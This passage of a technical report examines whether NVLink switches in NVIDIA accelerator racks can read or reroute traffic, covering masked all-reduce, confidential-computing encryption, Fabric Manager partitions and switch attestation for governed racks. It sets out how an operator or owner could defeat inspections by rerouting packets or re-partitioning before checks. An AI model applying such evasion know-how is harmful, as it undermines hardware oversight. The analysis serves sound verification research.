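- The switch adds them: 205 + 107 = 312, which is 56 modulo 256.
- The masks add up to 300, which is 44 modulo 256.
- Each accelerator subtracts 44 from 56 and gets 12, the correct total.

If the masks are random, 205 reveals nothing to the switch about the original number, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 255. The masks have to be new each time, because if the first accelerator reused 200 and sent 208, anyone watching would know that its number had risen by 3.

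In this simple form, every accelerator needs the sum of all the masks. If it generates the masks from shared keys, it has to generate 72 for each number in a full NVL72. It then also has every other accelerator's masks, so an attacker who controls one accelerator and the switch can read what all the others send.

The accelerators can avoid most of this work by choosing masks that cancel. If the first accelerator adds 200 and subtracts the second one's mask, it sends 5 + 200 − 100 = 105. The second still sends 7 + 100 = 107. The switch adds these to get 212, and each accelerator subtracts 200 to get the total, 12. However many accelerators take part, each one needs only two masks to hide its number and one to recover the total.

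In some systems, all the masks cancel in the addition, so whoever does the adding can read the total but not what each participant contributed. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes neighbour masking, in which each pair of participants shares a mask that one adds and the other subtracts. *Citadel* (2021) has a trusted program hand out masks that add up to zero, a job that a guard processor could do in a rack. In an NVL72, the switch would do the adding, and the total is the data that the model uses in its next calculation. At least one mask therefore has to remain after the addition.

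### Encrypted all-reduce in practice

*HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) presents an all-reduce built on this principle. The method is a form of homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. General-purpose homomorphic schemes are unsuitable here. According to the paper, most of them at least double the size of the data, which would cancel the saving from adding in the network, and some take minutes to add two 16-bit numbers.

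For integers, HEAR uses the cancelling masks described above. It generates them from secret keys with AES and changes them for every all-reduce. The masked integers take up no more bits than the originals, the total is exact, and the switch needs no new hardware.

Chrapek and colleagues tested it on a supercomputer with ordinary CPUs and a network of 12.5 GB/s per machine, and it consistently reached about 80% of the normal throughput. For very small messages, the masking added 7.1% to the communication time. In their simulations of training four AI models, each training step took 31% longer for the image model ResNet-152, which communicates only through all-reduce, and 3% to 17.5% longer for the other three, including GPT-3.

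These results don't carry over directly to an NVL72, where each Blackwell accelerator can send 900 GB/s, 72 times as much as a machine in the test. One CPU core could mask 9 GB of integers per second, so keeping up with one accelerator would take 100 such cores. The accelerators or dedicated circuits would have to do the masking instead.

Floating-point numbers, the usual format in AI, are harder to hide. A floating-point number has a fixed number of digits and an exponent that sets its scale, so adding a huge mask to a small number rounds the small number away. HEAR instead multiplies each number by a secret factor. With a factor of 1.5, the numbers 3 and 5 become 4.5 and 7.5. The switch adds them to get 12, and dividing by 1.5 gives 8. This works only if both accelerators use the same factor, because otherwise nobody can separate the two contributions once the switch has added them.

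The shared factor weakens the protection. The switch can't determine that the numbers are 3 and 5, but it can compute their ratio and detect when two numbers are equal. Chrapek and colleagues acknowledge that this scheme encrypts every participant's values the same way. They offer an alternative that encrypts them differently, but it loses more precision and requires the switch to multiply instead of add.

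The floating-point version also needs changes to the switch's adder. HEAR makes the exponent two bits longer and lets it wrap around like the hour on a clock, which standard floating-point circuits don't do. The scheme cannot directly represent zero or infinity. If the encrypted numbers must stay the same length as the originals, rounding errors grow almost tenfold. Chrapek and colleagues call the hardware changes minimal, but only NVIDIA could make them in an NVLink switch.

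The accelerators could instead convert their numbers to integers with an agreed scaling factor. NVIDIA's switches already add integers, so this might work on existing chips if their adders wrap around as masking requires. But the sum of 72 numbers can need seven more bits than any one of them. If accelerators in a group of eight widened 16-bit numbers to 32 bits to fit the sum, they would send 2.25 times the size of the original list, more than the 1.75 times sent in a ring.

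Masking also doesn't protect against alteration. If a compromised switch adds 3 to a masked number, the total rises by 3 and the receivers can't tell. To detect this, each sender can attach a tag that the switch adds up along with the data. For a masked number c, the tag is (s − c)/Z modulo a large prime, where s and Z are secret keys. The receivers multiply the summed tags by Z, add the summed data and check that the result equals the sum of the s values. Chrapek and colleagues estimate that these tags could add more than 200% to the data, and they know of no such tags for floating-point numbers. If the tags tripled the data, an NVLS all-reduce among eight accelerators would send almost twice as much as a ring.

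A later design, *NET-SA* (2025), gives the switch a smaller task. Each participant masks its gradients using a short secret seed. The switch adds up the seeds, and a central server adds up the masked gradients and uses the combined seed to remove the masks. The server still receives every participant's masked gradients, so the design lacks the traffic saving that makes NVLS attractive.

### Three ways to resolve the conflict

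A governed rack could keep end-to-end encryption by giving up reduction in the switch. The slowdown depends on the model. In the worst case that Jiang and colleagues measured, all-reduce took 49% of the time spent reading a prompt. If a ring takes 20% longer than NVLS, as the measured bandwidths suggest, reading the prompt takes 10% longer. If all-reduce time instead grows in proportion to the traffic, reading the prompt takes 27% longer. Petrie and Aarne guess that a guard system becomes a significant burden if it raises costs by 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations require it, or 20% if it has high-level support. By that standard, the slowdown could be a significant burden for developers who depend heavily on all-reduce. Mixture-of-experts models would slow down less because, as Verma and Drean note, NVLS does little for the traffic between experts.

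The rack's design could instead let the switch decrypt the data. The switch would then need keys and would have to prove its identity, as in UALink 2.0, and it might become a guarded device itself. Chrapek and colleagues object that in a large network nobody knows in advance which switches will take part, so all of them need the keys. This matters less in an NVL72, which has only 18 switch chips. Giving the switches keys only for all-reduce traffic would also limit the exposure.

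That trust might have to grow over time. Jiang and colleagues propose a switch that starts the all-reduce itself and reads the accelerators' memory directly. It would also convert compressed 8-bit numbers to a longer format, add them and compress the sum. In their simulation of eight accelerators, the design was up to 2.6 times faster than NVLS for large messages. However, the switch would control the operation as well as see the data.

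With masking, the switch could add the accelerators' numbers without being able to read them. Guard processors could hand out the masking keys, so that an accelerator outside an approved group couldn't unmask the group's totals. But nobody has shown that HEAR works at NVLink speeds. Its floating-point version also needs a new adder from NVIDIA, and protecting the data against alteration adds more traffic than NVLS saves. For racks built in the next few years, the realistic choice is to trust the switch or do without reduction in it.

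## What NVIDIA's systems encrypt, from Hopper to Vera Rubin

NVIDIA describes NVLink encryption only as part of confidential computing, which a customer has to turn on. Even with confidential computing on, Hopper servers leave NVLink traffic in plaintext. Blackwell servers encrypt it among up to eight accelerators, and NVIDIA says Vera Rubin racks encrypt it among all 72. NVIDIA's main publications on these features don't state which devices hold the keys, so readers have to infer whether a switch can read the traffic.

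| System | NVLink traffic with confidential computing on | Can the switch read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper servers, 8 accelerators | Plaintext (NVIDIA's statement) | Yes (follows from the plaintext) |
| Blackwell servers, up to 8 accelerators | Encrypted (NVIDIA's statement) | Probably not (inference) |
| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 racks | Mode apparently unavailable (inference) | Probably yes (inference) |
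| Vera Rubin NVL72 racks | Encrypted among all 72 (NVIDIA's statement) | Unknown |

### Hopper's Protected PCIe mode

HGX is NVIDIA's design for servers with eight accelerators, and the Hopper version has four NVLink switches. A customer works in a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer inside a trusted execution environment, to keep data from the server's operator. In NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, all eight accelerators and all four switches belong to one confidential virtual machine. The CPU and the accelerators exchange ciphertext through a bounce buffer, a staging area in memory that the operator can read. The accelerators send each other plaintext over NVLink, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

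In *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability*, NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. The customer therefore has to trust the switches, and attestation covers the configuration of both the switches and the accelerators. This is easier to justify because no other customer uses those switches while the confidential machine is running.

Someone with physical access could still read the plaintext. When a user asked about this on NVIDIA's developer forum, in a thread called *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, the person who replied agreed but listed three obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that decodes it may be hard to obtain. An attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to insert that equipment, and the modification might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. They described Protected PCIe mode as an explicit tradeoff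 between performance and security.

These obstacles would protect a governed rack less well. A government or company that wants to evade a rule on its own hardware has plenty of time to modify it, and no separate customer will complain about a disturbed signal. In an NVL72, the links also run through cables and connectors, which may be easier to tap than circuit-board wiring.

### Blackwell's eight-accelerator mode

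Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt and decrypt NVLink traffic at nearly the full speed of the link, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* It therefore doesn't have to use its general computing capacity for encryption, whereas Petrie and Aarne assumed in their estimate that the H100 would.

Nertney and Mandakolathur described the eight-accelerator mode in August 2025, before customers could use it. In release notes from the same month, NVIDIA (2025) limited Blackwell's confidential mode to one accelerator per virtual machine and called the limit temporary. A virtual machine with only one accelerator sends nothing over NVLink. One forum user found that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential machine with eight accelerators, and a reply promised support in a later release.

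A user then reported that eight-accelerator B200 systems worked with NVLink encryption under version 590 of NVIDIA's driver. The user was probably relying on what the software reported, since measuring on the wires would need special equipment. NVIDIA confirmed the feature in 2026, when its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed NVLink encryption for up to eight accelerators in the HGX B200 and HGX B300.

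The white paper also differs from the software on key replacement. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software replaces encryption keys automatically, but NVIDIA's release notes listed key replacement as unsupported in both Protected PCIe and Blackwell's single-accelerator mode. A general description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that a particular system has it.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the accelerators use 256-bit AES-GCM on every path in and out. This can't be literally true of Protected PCIe, where data leaves over NVLink in plaintext. Blackwell may well use AES-GCM on NVLink, but that general statement doesn't establish that it does, or that the receiving accelerator checks an authentication tag on every message.

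### The GB200 and GB300 racks

An eight-accelerator HGX server and an NVL72 can both contain Blackwell accelerators, but support for NVLink encryption in the server doesn't guarantee it in the rack. Three of NVIDIA's own statements suggest that the GB200 and GB300 racks lack it:

- NVIDIA names the HGX B200 and B300, with at most eight accelerators, as the systems that support confidential computing with NVLink encryption. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for running confidential applications in containers, a way of packaging software, also name HGX platforms.
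- Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell accelerators requires an Intel or AMD CPU with particular security features. The racks have Grace CPUs instead. In a comparison of its two CPUs, NVIDIA marks confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for its successor, Vera.
- NVIDIA calls the Vera Rubin NVL72 the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack. If the GB200 or GB300 NVL72 already had one, this would be false.

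*Secure AI*, a marketing page from the server maker Supermicro, does advertise confidential computing for the GB300 NVL72, but Supermicro seems to have reused a description of its HGX servers. The page attributes the protection to security features of Intel and AMD CPUs, which the rack doesn't contain.

In a third forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user learned that the GB10, a small Grace-Blackwell chip, lacks confidential computing and asked whether the GB200 lacks it too. Someone replied that the limit was specific to the GB10. This implies that the GB200 supports some form of confidential computing, but the reply gave no details and didn't mention NVLink or 72 accelerators.

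Other features of the racks are easy to confuse with encryption. NVIDIA says operators can assign the GB200's accelerators to virtual machines, but ordinary assignment doesn't require encryption. NVIDIA also lists multicast and isolation between users' jobs as features of the GB300 NVL72, but forwarding settings in the switches can keep jobs apart even if all their data is in plaintext.

This evidence makes it much more likely than not that NVLink traffic in GB200 and GB300 racks is unencrypted. Their accelerators may contain the same encryption circuits as the B200 and B300, in which case the racks lack only the CPU and software support. A third party couldn't turn the circuits on by itself, because NVIDIA controls the firmware. The accelerators could instead encrypt their data in software before sending it. At Petrie and Aarne's figure of 75 operations per byte, encrypting 1.8 TB/s of traffic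 would take 1.35 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each accelerator. Without software encryption, anyone designing guard processors for these racks should assume that the switches can read all the traffic they carry.

### Whether Blackwell's encryption is end-to-end

Verma and Drean of Tinfoil, a company that sells access to AI models running under confidential computing, make the clearest claim about the switch in Blackwell servers. They say that the switch is outside the trust boundary and can't work on plaintext, so confidential mode turns off multicast and in-switch reduction, and all-reduce falls back to encrypted transfers between accelerators.

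If the switch is outside the trust boundary and the encryption is sound, the switch can't have the keys. But Verma and Drean don't cite an NVIDIA document for the claim, and they may have inferred it from how the system behaves. An untrusted switch also makes Tinfoil's service more attractive. Their performance measurements are more credible in this respect, because many show their own product slowing down considerably.

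The observations around the claim vary in how well they separate the two designs:

| Observation | If encryption is end-to-end | If encryption is hop-by-hop |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink carries ciphertext | Expected | Expected |
| In-switch reduction is off | Unavoidable with AES-GCM | Possible |
| All-reduce uses transfers between accelerators | Expected | Expected once in-switch reduction is off |
| NVIDIA's attestation summary omits the switch | Expected | Surprising |

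A switch can't add up AES-GCM ciphertext, so using AES-GCM to encrypt traffic end to end rules out in-switch reduction. But the absence of in-switch reduction is not strong evidence of end-to-end encryption, because NVIDIA has also turned it off for a switch that could read everything. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA listed six software calls for setting up multicast as unsupported in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode. Programs use the same calls to set up in-switch reduction, so both features were unavailable even though NVLink carried plaintext and the customer trusted the switches. NVIDIA (2025) repeated the restriction later that year in its *Secure AI Operations Guide*.

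NVIDIA says in the guide that some of its restrictions follow from the nature of confidential computing and others from the current implementation, but it doesn't say which kind this one is. A hop-by-hop design for Blackwell could have the same restriction for a reason unrelated to keys. For example, NVIDIA may not have built a secure way to create multicast groups, or its switches may be able to decrypt packets for forwarding but not for arithmetic.

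The observation is only weak evidence for end-to-end encryption, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone considers hop-by-hop and end-to-end encryption equally likely, and thinks NVIDIA would leave in-switch reduction off in half of all plausible hop-by-hop designs. Learning that it is off should then raise their estimate for end-to-end encryption from 50% to 67%.

Verma and Drean write as if Hopper kept multicast in confidential mode, and they cite the loss of multicast on Blackwell as one reason Hopper has less overhead. This conflicts with NVIDIA's 2025 documents. Tinfoil tested with version 595 of the driver, while the August 2025 notes cover version 580, so NVIDIA may have added support between those versions. If it did, the inference becomes much stronger, because NVIDIA would have kept multicast where customers trust the switch and dropped it where the links are encrypted. The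 natural place to check is NVIDIA's confidential computing release notes for the 590 and 595 drivers.

There is less doubt that Blackwell lacks multicast in this mode. Verma and Drean describe a change NVIDIA made to SGLang, a program for serving language models, so that an important routine no longer required multicast and could use ordinary shared memory. NVIDIA lists the same change in the setup for its benchmark. But the change doesn't show why multicast is missing.

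The fallback to point-to-point transfers between accelerators doesn't settle whether the encryption is hop-by-hop or end-to-end either. "Point-to-point" describes which accelerator sends a message and which receives it, and the message passes through a switch in both cases.

Attestation is better evidence of whether the switches decrypt data. For Hopper, NVIDIA has customers check the switches as well as the accelerators. For Blackwell, NVIDIA describes evidence that includes the accelerator's report and measurements from the CPU's trusted execution environment, but it doesn't mention a switch. If the switch decrypted the data, leaving it out of the attestation evidence would be a serious gap in a product meant to protect customers from the server's operator. However, the description is a short overview and may be incomplete.

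The way NVIDIA assigns the hardware also favours end-to-end encryption. Protected PCIe gives all eight accelerators and all four switches to one virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that a Blackwell virtual machine can have up to eight accelerators, but don't mention switches. If two customers can each take four accelerators in the same server, neither can have exclusive use of the switches, and both would want to keep their keys out of them.

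Researchers could get firmer evidence by placing suitable equipment on both sides of a switch and comparing the encrypted payload going in with the payload coming out. If the two were identical, the switch had not re-encrypted the payload, though it might still have a copy of the key. If they differed, hop-by-hop encryption would be the simplest explanation, but NVIDIA could also have wrapped end-to-end encryption in a second layer for each link.

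Blackwell's eight-accelerator mode more likely uses end-to-end encryption than hop-by-hop encryption. The main evidence is Tinfoil's statement and the lack of switch attestation. The loss of multicast adds only a little support.

### How accelerators might get their NVLink keys

Something has to create and distribute the keys, even if only the accelerators use them. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how this works for the connection between the CPU and an accelerator. The driver, which runs in the customer's virtual machine, opens a protected session with the accelerator's firmware. The two then agree on a key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets them derive a shared secret over a line that others can read. The operator's software can't reach the hardware slots that hold the keys.

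The keys last only as long as the session. According to NVIDIA's guide, the system destroys them if the driver shuts down, and the accelerator must reset and erase its data before starting another session.

Nertney and Mandakolathur don't describe the equivalent steps for NVLink. The driver could generate the NVLink keys and send them to each accelerator through the sessions it has already opened. The customer's virtual machine would then have every key. Or the accelerators could agree on keys among themselves, so that only their firmware would have them. Both designs are end-to-end, and neither gives the server's operator the keys.

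The difference matters in a governed rack because the guard processor may have to check the customer. NVIDIA offers a version called Confidential Bare-Metal, in which an AI company controls dedicated machines and verifies them itself. If the company's driver distributes the NVLink keys, the company chooses which accelerators can decrypt each other's traffic, and a guard processor would need to take over distributing the keys. If the accelerators' firmware distributes them, the guard processor would need NVIDIA's cooperation.

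### What NVLink encryption costs

Verma and Drean compared a server with eight B300s (Blackwell accelerators) to one with eight H200s, running the same work with confidential computing on and off. Switching it also switched Intel's memory encryption, so the results include overhead on the CPU side. Most of the inference figures come from one run per setting, and the training figures from one run per mode, so small differences may be due to chance.

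For traffic between accelerators, they found:

| | 8 × B300, NVLink encrypted | 8 × H200, NVLink in plaintext |
|---|---|---|
| Delay added to each exchange of up to 1 MB | 10–15 microseconds | 9–13 microseconds |
| Share of normal bandwidth kept in large transfers | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The H200s didn't encrypt their NVLink traffic, so encryption can't have caused their delay. If the B300s' delay has the same source, encrypting the links adds only 1.5 microseconds, the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges. Verma and Drean attribute the shared delay to a fixed amount of work that the firmware does for every exchange in confidential mode, although they can't inspect NVIDIA's closed firmware. Link encryption could still be the main cause of the delay on Blackwell if NVIDIA had removed Hopper's delay and encryption had added another of almost the same size, but that would be quite a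 coincidence.

Encryption might also account for about five percentage points of the bandwidth loss, since the H200s lost 6% without encrypting NVLink and the B300s lost 11% with it encrypted. Other differences between the two generations could explain some of that gap.

These measurements can't show whether the switch decrypts the traffic. Hop-by-hop encryption would add a decryption and an encryption inside the switch, but dedicated circuits could probably do both in well under a microsecond, a difference too small to detect when the added delay varies by several microseconds.

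Short delays add up when a model needs many exchanges. A model with 60 layers and two all-reduces per layer performs 120 all-reduces for each token it generates. If confidential mode adds 10–15 microseconds to each, it would add 1.2–1.8 milliseconds per token. Verma and Drean saw this effect when they split the model Kimi K2.6 across different numbers of B300s. With a single request, confidential mode kept 59% of normal throughput on four accelerators and 46% on eight. With 128 requests at once, it kept 73% on four and 68% on eight. The loss of multicast probably also contributed to the slowdown.

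Communication with the CPU added more overhead than link encryption did. The CPU sends an accelerator hundreds or thousands of commands for each step of a model's work, and on the B300 the time to issue one rose from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. Verma and Drean found that most of this extra time came from preparing the encryption rather than the encryption itself.

Software can avoid much of the slowdown by grouping commands and letting other work continue during transfers. When Kimi K2.6 ran on an inference program not adapted for confidential computing, the time between tokens rose by 49–118%, depending on the load. With software NVIDIA had adapted, the increase fell to about 1% in the best cases.

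NVIDIA measured smaller throughput losses than most of Tinfoil's. On an HGX B300, the losses were 1.0–7.5% for Qwen 3.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 397 GB, more than the 288 GB on one B300, so the test must have used NVLink. NVIDIA ran its adapted version of SGLang, which explains at least part of the difference from Tinfoil's worst results. It also left SGLang's symmetric-memory option off in the baseline. This option can speed up communication between accelerators, so turning it on in the baseline might have increased the measured loss.

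A guard system might need encrypted NVLink but not confidential virtual machines, in which case it could avoid the slow exchanges with the CPU. Dedicated circuits encrypt with little overhead, but in-switch reduction would remain a problem. Verma and Drean expect that NVIDIA can fix the slow commands, but they consider the loss of multicast a more structural problem.

### Vera Rubin's rack-scale claims

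NVIDIA says that the Vera Rubin NVL72 forms a single trusted execution environment from the rack's 72 accelerators, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. The earlier modes did not cover a whole rack. The rack encrypts PCIe traffic and the direct links between CPUs and accelerators, which NVIDIA calls NVLink-C2C. NVIDIA also lists NVLink encryption for data moving between accelerators.

VentureBeat reported that the rack "encrypts every bus", which could be true with either hop-by-hop or end-to-end encryption. If the encryption is hop-by-hop, data is encrypted on every bus, but each of the rack's 36 switch chips still decrypts about a 36th of the traffic.

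NVIDIA promises "end-to-end encryption" for traffic between CPUs and accelerators, among accelerators, and to and from other devices. For traffic among accelerators, this could mean that only the accelerators hold the keys. But the sentence lists the kinds of connection that NVIDIA protects, so "end-to-end" could equally mean that every connection is encrypted. Elsewhere in the same article, NVIDIA uses "end-to-end" to describe telemetry and a software workflow, where the term has nothing to do with keys.

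NVIDIA's descriptions of what customers have to trust don't agree on the NVLink switches. Its attestation service can check the CPUs, accelerators, network cards, firmware, drivers and the running workload. The list doesn't name the switches, which would make sense if they handled only ciphertext. But NVIDIA says on its confidential computing page that the rack's security domain includes "interconnects". If that term covers the switches as well as the links, customers may have to trust the switches too. The firmware on the attestation list might also include the switches' firmware.

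In-switch reduction would be a more useful clue for Vera Rubin than for Blackwell. NVIDIA says each Vera Rubin switch tray can perform 14.4 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations per second on the data passing through it. It says this can halve all-reduce traffic and shorten the running time of models split within their layers by up to 20%. It doesn't say whether this in-switch computation works when confidential computing is on.

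If in-switch reduction works in confidential mode, the switches can almost certainly decrypt the all-reduce traffic. The alternative would be a masking scheme like HEAR, but nothing NVIDIA has announced suggests one. The switches might still be unable to read other messages if NVIDIA uses separate keys for combined operations. If in-switch reduction doesn't work in confidential mode, the uncertainty is the same as for Blackwell, since NVIDIA could have turned it off for other reasons.

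None of NVIDIA's statements about Vera Rubin establishes which devices hold the NVLink keys. Its patents, its engineers' talks at the Hot Chips conference and the source code of its open kernel driver might give a more exact answer. The most useful evidence would be a specification that names the devices holding each key and an attestation report that shows whether the switches are among them.

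## Who programs the switch and what can be verified about it

An NVLink switch uses a routing table to find the port that leads to each receiver. The software that fills in this table never handles the accelerators' data, but whoever controls it decides which accelerators can reach each other. Attestation of the accelerators doesn't cover this software.

### Fabric Manager and the NVLink Subnet Manager

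Two NVIDIA programs, Fabric Manager and the NVLink Subnet Manager, direct traffic through the switches. NVIDIA (2019) describes them in a guide to eight-accelerator servers, which it has since updated for Blackwell. In earlier generations, Fabric Manager directed the traffic alone. Blackwell's switches share part of their design with NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches, so NVIDIA adapted its InfiniBand routing program to create the NVLink Subnet Manager, which now writes the switches' routing tables. Fabric Manager sets up the links and the routing on the accelerators' side. It also handles requests to create partitions, which are groups of accelerators that may communicate over NVLink.

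In its user guide for the GB200 rack, NVIDIA lists what the Subnet Manager does:

1. It discovers which devices the NVLink links connect.
2. It assigns an ID to the NVLink ports on accelerators and switches.
3. It calculates the routes and writes them into the switches' tables.
4. It programs a partition key for the partitions.
5. It monitors the network for changes.

In InfiniBand, a partition key is a 15-bit number that marks a packet as belonging to a group, and devices reject packets from groups they aren't in. NVLink's partition key probably works the same way, since it comes from InfiniBand and NVLink's partition numbers, 1 to 32,766, fit in 15 bits. Neither key encrypts anything.

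According to NVIDIA's partition guide (2025), an administrator can form a partition from any set of accelerators in an NVL72, but each accelerator can belong to only one partition at a time. By default, the rack starts with a single partition that contains all 72. The software configures both the accelerators and the switches to keep traffic inside a partition. These two barriers protect against a faulty device, but not against someone who controls the software that sets them both.

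### Where the software runs

In an eight-accelerator server, both programs normally run on the host computer with administrator rights. An operator who divides the server among several customers can move the programs to a privileged virtual machine called a service VM. Customers then get accelerators in their own virtual machines but can't see the switches from there. NVIDIA also supports a mode in which a customer who rents all eight accelerators runs Fabric Manager.

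In an NVL72, the programs come with the switch trays' operating system. According to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, one tray acts as the leader and runs the NMX-Controller, the service that contains both programs. Administrators create and change partitions by sending commands to the controller over the network or by logging in to the switch tray. People who run AI jobs on the rack can see their accelerators' state and partition, but NVIDIA leaves changes to the administrator.

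NVIDIA's guide for the servers says trusted software must control the switches because customers' virtual machines may be untrustworthy. This protects customers from one another, but because the operator or owner normally runs Fabric Manager, it doesn't protect a confidential computing customer from the operator or help an inspector check a rack's owner.

### Phala's tests on a B300 server

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested confidential virtual machines on a server with eight B300 accelerators. Both work at Phala, a company that sells confidential computing. In their set-up, the host ran Fabric Manager and the Subnet Manager, and each tenant (a customer using part of the server) received one partition.

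Fabric Manager offered 15 possible partitions: one with all eight accelerators, two with four, four with two and eight with one. Unlike the administrator of an NVL72, the operator had to choose from this fixed list. Activating or deactivating a partition took 10–20 seconds.

In a confidential virtual machine with two accelerators, the driver reported that NVLink encryption was on, and data moved from one accelerator to the other at 510 GB/s. That is 45 times the 11.3 GB/s that a single program could send from the CPU to an accelerator in confidential mode, but only 57% of the 900 GB/s that a Blackwell accelerator can send over NVLink. Yin and Wang didn't run the same test with encryption off, so encryption may not be the cause of the shortfall.

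They then ran two such virtual machines at once. Each could see only its own two accelerators, not the network cards through which the host manages the switches. In an earlier test, two virtual machines with four accelerators each started together and their accelerators passed attestation, but neither machine ran a workload.

These results add some support to the view that Blackwell's encryption is end-to-end, because they confirm that tenants share the switches. The server has only two switch chips, and every accelerator connects to both.

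Yin and Wang couldn't run a workload on all eight accelerators because a bug left outdated partition information in the host's Fabric Manager. They also didn't test collective operations such as all-reduce, or compare NVLink's speed with encryption on and off. Their B300 figures come from single runs, and they have since returned the server. They report no test in which a dishonest operator changed the routes, so the experiment shows only that the partitions separated tenants when Fabric Manager worked as intended.

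### The attestation gap

A tenant on this server can verify its own virtual machine through TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. It can also check the accelerators' attestation reports, confirm whether the accelerators are in confidential mode, and see the NVLink connections that its driver reports. Yin and Wang found that the tenant can't verify which Fabric Manager program the operator runs, how the operator has configured it, or what the switches' routing tables contain. Phala has a commercial reason to play down this gap, which makes its account more credible.

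Suppose a tenant has accelerators A and B, and the operator controls accelerator C in the same server. The operator changes the routing table so that packets from A to B go to C instead. The table below covers the case where the operator has also configured C to accept them.

| | No encryption | Hop-by-hop | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| C can read data that A sends to B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C can answer A's request to read B's memory with false data | Yes | Yes | No |
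| The operator can block or delay the traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With hop-by-hop encryption, the switch re-encrypts A's packet for whichever link the routing table gives, so C receives a packet it can decrypt. An operator can therefore defeat the encryption without compromising a switch. Attesting the switch's firmware wouldn't reveal the attack, because the firmware is genuine and works as designed.

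B would be missing its data, so the tenant's job would probably fail or produce wrong results. The operator could hide the attack better by having C pass the data on to B, or by making the switch send copies to both, if the hardware allows either.

With end-to-end encryption, C lacks the key, so it can't read A's data or forge answers that pass A's tag check. This protects a tenant from false routing only if the operator can't use Fabric Manager or the Subnet Manager to influence which accelerators get the keys. If every accelerator that joins a partition automatically received the partition's keys, the operator could add C and read everything. NVIDIA's descriptions of the two programs don't mention NVLink encryption keys.

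The problem is different in a governed rack, where the owner may control A, B and C and want them to work together in breach of a limit on cluster size. In that case A takes part in the breach, and a false route connects accelerators that the owner wants connected.

### Why routing tables are weak evidence of joint work

Even accurate routing tables would give an inspector weak evidence of which accelerators are working together, because they show which accelerators are allowed to communicate, not which ones do. In the NVL72's default partition, the tables can be identical whether the rack runs one job on 72 accelerators or 72 unrelated jobs.

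Small partitions would make the tables more informative. If the rack were divided into nine partitions of eight accelerators, an inspector who could trust the tables and the matching settings on the accelerators would know that no group larger than eight could exchange data over NVLink. The groups could still exchange data through their network cards, at about an eighteenth of NVLink's speed, because NVLink routing does not cover the InfiniBand network between racks.

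Accelerators in different partitions can also share a path inside the compute tray. A feature called Extended GPU Memory lets accelerators use part of the CPU's memory. Two accelerators attached to the same Grace CPU can both reach this memory over their direct links to the CPU, without using NVLink switches, so someone who checked only the switches' routing tables would miss this path. In its partition guide, NVIDIA warns that this violates the isolation between the two accelerators if they belong to different partitions. It recommends turning the feature off unless the partition consists of whole compute trays.

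Partitions can also change between inspections. If an inspector read the tables at noon every day, the owner could divide the rack into small groups shortly before noon and recombine them afterwards. Changing a partition took under half a minute on Phala's server. The owner of an NVL72 would also have to stop and restart the job, but that might take only a few minutes a day.

The inspector would also need to know which accelerators the partition contains. Administrators can define an NVL72 partition by the accelerators' unique IDs or by their locations in the rack. If they define it by location, replacing a compute tray changes which accelerators are in the partition without changing its definition.

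Traffic measurements would be better evidence of joint work than routing tables. NVIDIA's software already collects them from the switches, but the owner runs that software too. The distribution of encryption keys could also be evidence if guard processors controlled it.

### Switch attestation in NVL72 racks

NVIDIA offers attestation for the GB200 rack's switch trays. Its documentation lists signed measurements of the firmware on the switch chips, a reprogrammable chip, and the tray's management controller and CPU. Dedicated security chips, called roots of trust, take and sign these measurements. Another security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), records some start-up settings and the software that starts the operating system. The list doesn't include Fabric Manager, the Subnet Manager or the routing tables.

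Each switch tray has five components that report firmware measurements, so a full check of the rack's nine trays involves 45 signed firmware reports, plus nine from the TPMs. According to NVIDIA, the inspector compares the firmware measurements with reference values that the company publishes and signs. The two switch chips in a tray share one set of reference values because they should run the same firmware.

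An inspector needs a login to the tray's management system to request the reports, so the owner has to cooperate. The inspector can include a new random number in each request to prevent the owner from replaying an old report. The owner might still obtain a report from an honest tray in another rack, so the inspector also has to know which signing keys belong to the trays under inspection.

The TPM check covers little of the software that runs on the tray. In a December version of its documentation, NVIDIA (2025) provided reference values for only two of the eight TPM registers it listed. One covers the basic start-up firmware, and the other covers secure boot, which allows the tray to start only signed software. The register that records the boot loaders has no reference value, so an inspector could check the rules for starting software but couldn't use NVIDIA's values to identify the boot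 loader that actually started. Nor could the inspector use them to identify Fabric Manager, which starts later.

For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA built attestation into the NVLink 6 switch chip itself, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. The 51 entries in NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* include firmware versions, hashes (digital fingerprints) of the firmware and its configuration, and the chip's device type. They also show whether anyone has applied a debugging token since the last reset, which could reveal that someone has loaded special debugging firmware onto the chip.

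None of the entries is a routing table, and the configuration hashes are unlikely to cover one, because NVIDIA publishes reference values for the hashes and can't know in advance how each owner will partition a rack. The entries don't cover NVLink encryption either, so they don't show whether Vera Rubin's switches can decrypt traffic. Switch attestation alone doesn't settle this, since NVIDIA also offers it for the GB200 rack, where NVLink traffic is probably unencrypted.

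### Proposed repairs

Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into an attestable service VM and signing the routing state. They mention a third, later step, in which devices attest their connections to a confidential VM under the TDISP standard. They present these ideas as a plausible path and don't give a detailed design.

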